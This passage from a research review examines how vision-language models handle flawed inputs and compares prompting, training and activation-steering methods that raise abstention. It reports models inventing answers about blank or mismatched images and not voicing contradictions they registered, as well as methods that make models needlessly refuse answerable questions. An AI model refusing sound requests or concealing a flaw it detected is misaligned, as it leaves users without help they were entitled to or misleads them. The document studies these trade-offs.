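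Adding the direction had little effect on Qwen3-VL 8B under the plain prompt. Pramono and colleagues suggest that this prompt blocks an existing signal from reaching the output. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the signal has little influence on the reply unless the prompt mentions abstention. The team did these runs before correcting faulty benchmark items and changing how it ran this model. In the corrected results, the instruction helped Qwen3-VL 8B much less, and abstention on flawed items reached only 39%. There is therefore less evidence of a blocked ability in the model the team studied most closely.

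One comparison shows that a probe can detect a signal that has little effect on the model's reply. A probe trained on Qwen3-VL 8B's activity for shortened videos also separated videos with a hidden outcome from their controls, with an AUROC of 0.88. But adding the direction from the shortened videos raised abstention on those controls only from 0% to 2%. Adding the direction from the hidden-outcome videos raised it to 46%, so the model could be steered on these items. The comparison is rough because the probes and the steering used different layers.

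Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent a general tendency to hedge. They also note that large changes may put a model into states that never occur normally, and that their experiments do not show whether models depend on this direction when they abstain naturally.

In another experiment, He and Chen trained a model so that its signal during normal answering matched its signal when judging answerability, but the improvement was negligible. Nguyen and colleagues had more success using a probe's output to adjust the scores of the answer options. This raised average accuracy across sound and false premises by 9.9 points and lowered accuracy on sound premises by at most three points. The information was therefore useful, but the researchers had to train the probe with the correct labels and connect it to the model's output themselves.

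### Compliance, habit or failure to check

Yan and colleagues blame training that favours compliance, which teaches the model not to contradict the user even when it detects the flaw. GPT-4o's unmentioned contradictions fit this, as does the earlier case in which Qwen3.5-Plus concluded that there was no licence plate and then gave a location for it. But compliance is a poor explanation for the TRAPSBench results. In the original runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55% of the questions with a false premise about these scenes but on only 6.5% of the shortened videos, even though only objecting to a false premise contradicts the user. The false premises were probably easier to detect, since some were obviously absurd, so the comparison does not rule out compliance.

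Like Davis, He and Chen suggest that models learn a habit of answering in training. This habit would make an objection unlikely whatever the model's activity contains. It would explain why a short instruction has such a large effect and why signals can be readable but have little influence. It explains the results of Nguyen and colleagues less easily. Their multiple-choice questions always included options for reporting an incorrect visual or audio detail, but seven of the eight open models chose the right option for at most 16% of the false visual premises and 7% of the false audio premises. Prompts that warned of false premises or asked about them directly did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94% of the false visual premises, but it correctly answered only 50% of the visual questions without false premises.

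The remaining possibility is that models do not check for flaws unless something prompts them to. The invented observations in TRAPSBench and the rarity of written doubt fit this explanation. The VAD-R probes are evidence against it in one small model, although the model's internal activity may differ without the model having completed a check. Researchers cannot probe the internal activity of closed models such as GPT-5 Pro, so failure to check could still explain some of the largest gains.

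Copying activity between runs could distinguish failure to check from the other two explanations. Researchers would record a model's activity on a flawed video under the plain prompt, then copy it into a run on the matching control with the instruction to abstain if necessary. If the model then answered "I don't know", it would already have registered the problem under the plain prompt. If only activity recorded with the instruction had this effect, the instruction probably caused the check. Pramono and colleagues tried a rough version with average directions in Qwen3-VL 8B. In instructed runs on controls, adding directions from plain runs raised abstention to 54%, and adding directions from instructed runs raised it to 60%. This supports the view that the signal was already present under the plain prompt, but the experiment used exaggerated changes and averages over many items.

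Separating compliance from habit would require a different experiment. Researchers could present the same false claim either as the user's belief or as a stranger's caption that the user is asking about. A model that avoids contradicting the user should object more often to the caption, while one with a habit of answering should object about equally often to both. Researchers could also test the same model after it has learned from example dialogues, and again after training that rewards replies people rate highly. If the first test already showed the model failing to report flaws it had registered, the habit of answering would be enough to explain the problem. If the failure appeared only in the second test, compliance would be the better explanation.

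## What makes models handle flawed inputs better, and at what cost?

Prompts, further training and changes to a model's internal activity can all make the model flag flawed inputs more often. Most of these methods also make it decline questions it could have answered. Where researchers have measured this effect, models lost from about 1% to more than 80% of their correct answers.

### Prompts

Yan and colleagues tried three additions to the flawed requests in RUMS. The first told the model to be a cautious assistant that puts correctness above compliance. The second let it either answer or ask one clarifying question. The third required it to begin with a clarifying question. A question counted as a success if it was about the hidden flaw.

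| Model | No addition | Cautious persona | May ask | Must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 46.3% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.6% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 22.8% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 16.4% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.7% | 22.9% | 11.5% | 46.9% |

The persona raised the scores of both o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points. GPT-4o improved most on impossible tasks (37 points) but got slightly worse at handling ambiguous references, perhaps because a warning about accuracy and safety gives it little reason to ask which of several mugs the user means.

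Letting models ask questions raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points and o3's by only one. When the models asked, at least 97% of their questions were about the flaw, but GPT-4o asked roughly half the time and o3 only 14% of the time. Phi-3.5-Vision got worse, although Yan and colleagues write that every model benefited. They calculated the gains they report for that model and two other small ones from the wrong baselines.

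Every request in RUMS is flawed, so a needless question could never count against a model. The scores above 94% therefore do not show good judgement about when to ask. Even if a user asked for the only laptop on the desk to be put away, the same prompt would still make the model ask a question.

The scores suggest that the models could find the flaw when they had to ask a question. GPT-4o scored 96.3% overall, so even if it got every other item right, its questions concerned at least 91% of the contradictions. When asked a yes/no question, it had confirmed only 29% of them. Writing a question may have given it more opportunity to compare the details, or the judge may have accepted questions that only mentioned the disputed detail.

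VAD-R, which He and Chen published in September 2026, does have control items. Its unanswerable questions are most often about a detail that is too small or hidden. Models rejected far more of these questions when asked to judge whether they were answerable, but the downside varied widely between models. The table shows the rejection rates for four models.

| Model | Unanswerable: answering → judging | Answerable: answering → judging |
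|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% → 89.4% | 0.0% → 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% → 86.0% | 0.0% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% → 96.7% | 2.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% → 98.7% | 3.3% → 61.6% |

An application could first ask the model whether a question can be answered, and request an answer only after a "yes". With GPT-5.4 mini, this check would catch most unanswerable questions but also block a tenth of the answerable ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it would block most of the answerable questions.

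Instructions to abstain can be even more damaging in small models. *Dr. No* tested one on LLaVA-1.6 7B using UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers made unanswerable by altering the image or wording. Abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but correct answers to the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. On questions about long documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost less than three points when a prompt warned it about wrong answers. A prompt that works well on one model therefore needs retesting on others.

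### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues supply the blank and wrong images that ordinary training leaves out. Their method, TIDE, has two stages:

1. **Match questions with images.** For each question, the model receives the right image and four wrong ones. Training adjusts only the projector, the part that converts image features for the language model, so that the question matches the right image best. It does not use the answers.
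2. **Practise declining.** The projector stays fixed while small added components in the language model learn from 3,000 questions, each shown with four images. With the right image, the target is the correct answer. With a black image, a wrong image of the same type or a wrong image of another type, the target is a sentence that declines and gives the reason.

If $s_0$ is the score for how well the question matches the right image and $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the scores for the wrong ones, the loss in the matching stage is

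$$-\log \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}.$$

A model that scored all five images equally would have a loss of $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The loss approaches zero as the correct image's score rises further above the other four.

The team tested 15 trained versions of 10 open models on 1,000 new questions. A reply to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image actually showed. Mirage rates fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. The true rates are probably lower both before and after, because when people checked a sample, only about 60% of the replies the judge had flagged were mirages.

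The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different type | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same type | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same type as the correct one remain hard for models to reject, especially chest X-rays. A model can reject a street photo paired with a question about lungs without examining it closely, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray it has to detect that a particular detail is missing. Sometimes no detail may be missing. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, another patient's X-ray supports a clear answer, and only the patient's name or number would reveal the mix-up. Replies to these images were also harder for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed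 on 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same type, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank images.

False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The contrast was greater in InternVL3-8B, where one run had 13.5% mirages and 6.2% false abstentions, and another had 2.9% and 44.3%. Much of this variation comes from how readily each version declines to answer, which developers can adjust after training. For one Qwen run, lowering the score of the word that begins a refusal cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from about 6% to 10.3%.

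Training a model to object to one kind of flaw may not help it with another. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen only on valid and blank images, it stopped describing blank images but still accepted 92% of the wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77%, and training it on an existing dataset of false premises to reject left the rate at 74%.

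The effect carried over to new subjects. When the team left one of the ten subject areas out of training, mirages in that area were almost as rare as when they included it. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. But blurring valid images raised false abstentions from 29% to 63% in one run, which would be a problem for people whose blurred photos are still readable.

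The benefit of the matching stage is less clear. On the questions used during development, practising refusals alone produced 6.1% mirages and 22.2% false abstentions, while using both stages produced 6.0% and 29.2%. The formal proof behind the matching stage also applies to a different loss, and when the team tried that loss, mirages stayed near their original level.

People who cannot retrain a model could use a filter. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image and a text match, to block poorly matched inputs. With Qwen, the filter did about as well as TIDE on mirages and false abstentions, but accuracy on valid images was 38%, compared with 45% for TIDE and 55% for the original model.

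### Rewarding requests for a better view

TIDE teaches a model to decline, but a user who can move the camera would often prefer a request for another photo. De Min and colleagues trained two small models to make such requests, using sketches and everyday photos, some clear and some not. As in ProactiveBench, the models chose their replies from a list. For each image, training sampled eight replies, scored them and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer or "I do not know" scored 0, and a valid request scored $r$, which the researchers set at 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

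If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ on average and asking earns $r$. The model should therefore answer when

$$p > r.$$

At $r = 0.5$, a model should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. At $r = 1$, it can never gain by answering instead of asking. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made about 15 requests per item at that setting and rarely answered.

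With $r = 0.75$, the same model answered 38.6% of ProactiveBench items correctly, up from 11.0%, and made 1.2 requests per item. Its average accuracy rose from 7% to 48% on the two tasks it had practised and from 13% to 35% on the five new ones. The original model averaged 81% on those five when it received clear images from the start.

On new tasks, accuracy rose from 12% to 56% for videos that began before the important moment, but only from 0% to 14% for objects hidden behind blocks. The test also doesn't show whether the model would think to ask if it weren't given a list of options.

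A valid request earned the same reward whether or not the image was already clear. The reward scheme also gave the model no reason to abstain, since "I do not know" earned no more than a wrong guess. This is acceptable if another view is always available, but risky otherwise.

### Using signals inside the model

He and Chen had found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions even when its replies did not. Their method, Rep2Act, trains the model to make that distinction explicit at the start of each reply:

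1. A small classifier learns to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the question is answerable.
2. The model learns to begin its reply with A for answerable or U for unanswerable. Training penalises it unless the correct letter leads by a set margin.
3. A further penalty discourages the rest of the reply from contradicting the letter.
4. In use, software combines the classifier's probability that the question is answerable with the model's own probability for A. If the result is below 50%, the reply begins with U.

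For the 3B model, the software weights the two probabilities equally. If the classifier gives 30% and the model gives 60%, the average is 45%, so the model declines.

Rep2Act raised this model's abstention rate on unanswerable VAD-R questions from 13.3% to 86.0%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it attempted from 100% to 86.7%. He and Chen conclude that the method does not cause excessive refusal, partly because scores on three ordinary benchmarks fell by less than half a point. However, they ran those benchmarks without the classifier's estimate, and refusing to answer 13% of answerable questions would bother many users.

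Asking the models whether a question was answerable would have achieved much of this without training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 83.4% of the questions correctly when asked, compared with 88.7% after Rep2Act training. Training made a larger difference for the 3B model, raising its accuracy from 74.7% to 86.3%.

The skill transferred poorly to other tests. On TUBench, which covers code, geometry, tables and photos, the 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 56.8% of the time, up from 53.3%. On UNK-VQA, its accuracy on this choice rose from 50.6% to 55.4%. Random choices would have scored about 50%.

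One reason may be that benchmarks differ in the clues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. On items where Miyai and colleagues had deleted the correct option, a classifier that saw only the question and options identified the unanswerable versions with 99.8% accuracy. In TUBench's table questions, a classifier that saw only the image reached 99.7%, because the unanswerable versions had blank cells. On VAD-R, neither kind of classifier beat chance. A model trained on VAD-R has to learn something other than these clues, and what it learns may be more useful with real photos but doesn't help on tests where such clues are common.

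*Dr. No*, published in November 2026, changes a model's activity without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran LLaVA-1.6 7B on 25,000 practice questions that included an "Unanswerable" option. They found the features most associated with correct abstentions and those most associated with correct answers, and selected the top three of each. With $v_A$ and $v_C$ for the combined directions of the two groups, the activity $h$ in one layer becomes

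$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is fixed. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to leave answerable questions unaffected.

On UNK-VQA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, but correct answers to answerable questions fell by about a sixth, from 37.5% to 31.5%. Processing time rose by only 1%. On the tests that Miyai and colleagues adapted from MMBench, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one point, while the share of pairs on which the model handled both versions rose by 4 to 8 points.

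*Dr. No* has only a small advantage over simpler methods. Its harmonic mean on UNK-VQA was 38.7%, compared with 38.2% for changing the model's internal activity without an autoencoder and 37.3% for rejecting low-confidence answers. When the correct option was missing, rejecting low-confidence answers handled 41.3% of the pairs and *Dr. No* handled 30.2%, but rejection lowered the score on the ordinary versions by about 19 points more. In all of these tests, the model was told how to abstain, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would detect flaws unprompted.

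### Comparing the methods

The gains in this table come from different tests and models, so they cannot rank the methods.

| Method and model | What it requires | Gain on flawed inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious persona, GPT-4o | A few sentences | Flaws pointed out: 35% → 51% | Not measured on sound requests |
| Compulsory question, GPT-4o | A sentence | Flaws raised: 35% → 96% | An extra turn on every request |
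| Answerability check, GPT-5.4 mini | An extra model call | Unanswerable questions rejected: 12% → 89% | 10% of answerable questions rejected |
| TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Access to the model and 12,000 examples | Mirages: 45% → 9% | False abstentions: 3% → 15% |
| Rewarded requests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Access to the model and tasks with better views | Correct after asking: 11% → 39% | Extra turns, and endless requests if the reward is too high |
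| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Access to the model and labelled questions | Abstention: 13% → 86% | 13% of answerable questions declined |
| *Dr. No*, LLaVA-1.6 7B | Access to the model and a sparse autoencoder | Abstention: 33% → 50% | Correct answers: 37.5% → 31.5% |

Someone using a closed model through its API can apply only the prompts and the answerability check, but the check with GPT-5.4 mini separated answerable from unanswerable VAD-R questions about as well as Rep2Act did with a small model. Training is more useful to developers, who can include many kinds of flaw in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models still benefited, with TIDE reducing the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 28% to 10%.

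### When extra caution pays

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and 125 of them are unanswerable, about the same rate as in the two-week study of blind and low-vision people. At the VAD-R rates, Rep2Act would make the 3B model decline 91 more of the unanswerable questions, but also 116 more of the answerable ones. The extra caution is worthwhile if a misleading answer is more than $116/91$, or about 1.3, times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 10 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, Rep2Act would prevent 7 misleading answers and cause 132 more needless refusals, so a misleading answer would have to be 18 times as bad for the extra caution to be worthwhile.

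In general, let $f$ be the share of flawed inputs, $\Delta d$ the increase in suitable responses to them, and $\Delta b$ the increase in needless refusals of sound inputs. If a misleading answer costs $m$ and a needless refusal costs $n$, caution pays when

$$f\,\Delta d\,m > (1-f)\,\Delta b\,n, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{m}{n} > \frac{1-f}{f} \cdot \frac{\Delta b}{\Delta d}.$$

The table gives this break-even ratio for three cases, using the VAD-R results. The highest rate of flawed inputs is the one in VizWiz.

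| Method | 1% flawed | 12.5% flawed | 28.6% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability check, GPT-5.4 mini | 12.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Answerability check, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the check would be worthwhile for almost any use in which an eighth of the questions were unanswerable. If only 1% were unanswerable, it would be worthwhile for questions about medicine labels but probably not for questions about the colour of a jumper. These ratios apply when the model would have answered all the refused questions correctly. The check is more worthwhile than the table shows if some of those answers would have been wrong, or if the model asks for a clearer photo instead of just refusing.

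Each further increase in caution also tends to add more false abstentions for every mirage it prevents. In the Qwen run that Ahmed and colleagues adjusted, the original model had a mirage rate of 44.7% and a false abstention rate of 1.6%. These rates were 10.3% and 10.0% at the milder setting, and 6.0% and 29.2% at the stricter one. If 50 of 1,000 images were blank or wrong, moving from the original model to the milder setting would prevent 17 mirages and add 80 false abstentions. Moving from the milder to the stricter setting would prevent only two more mirages and add 182 false abstentions. A mirage would have to be about five times as bad as a false abstention to justify the first move, and about 85 times as bad to justify the second.
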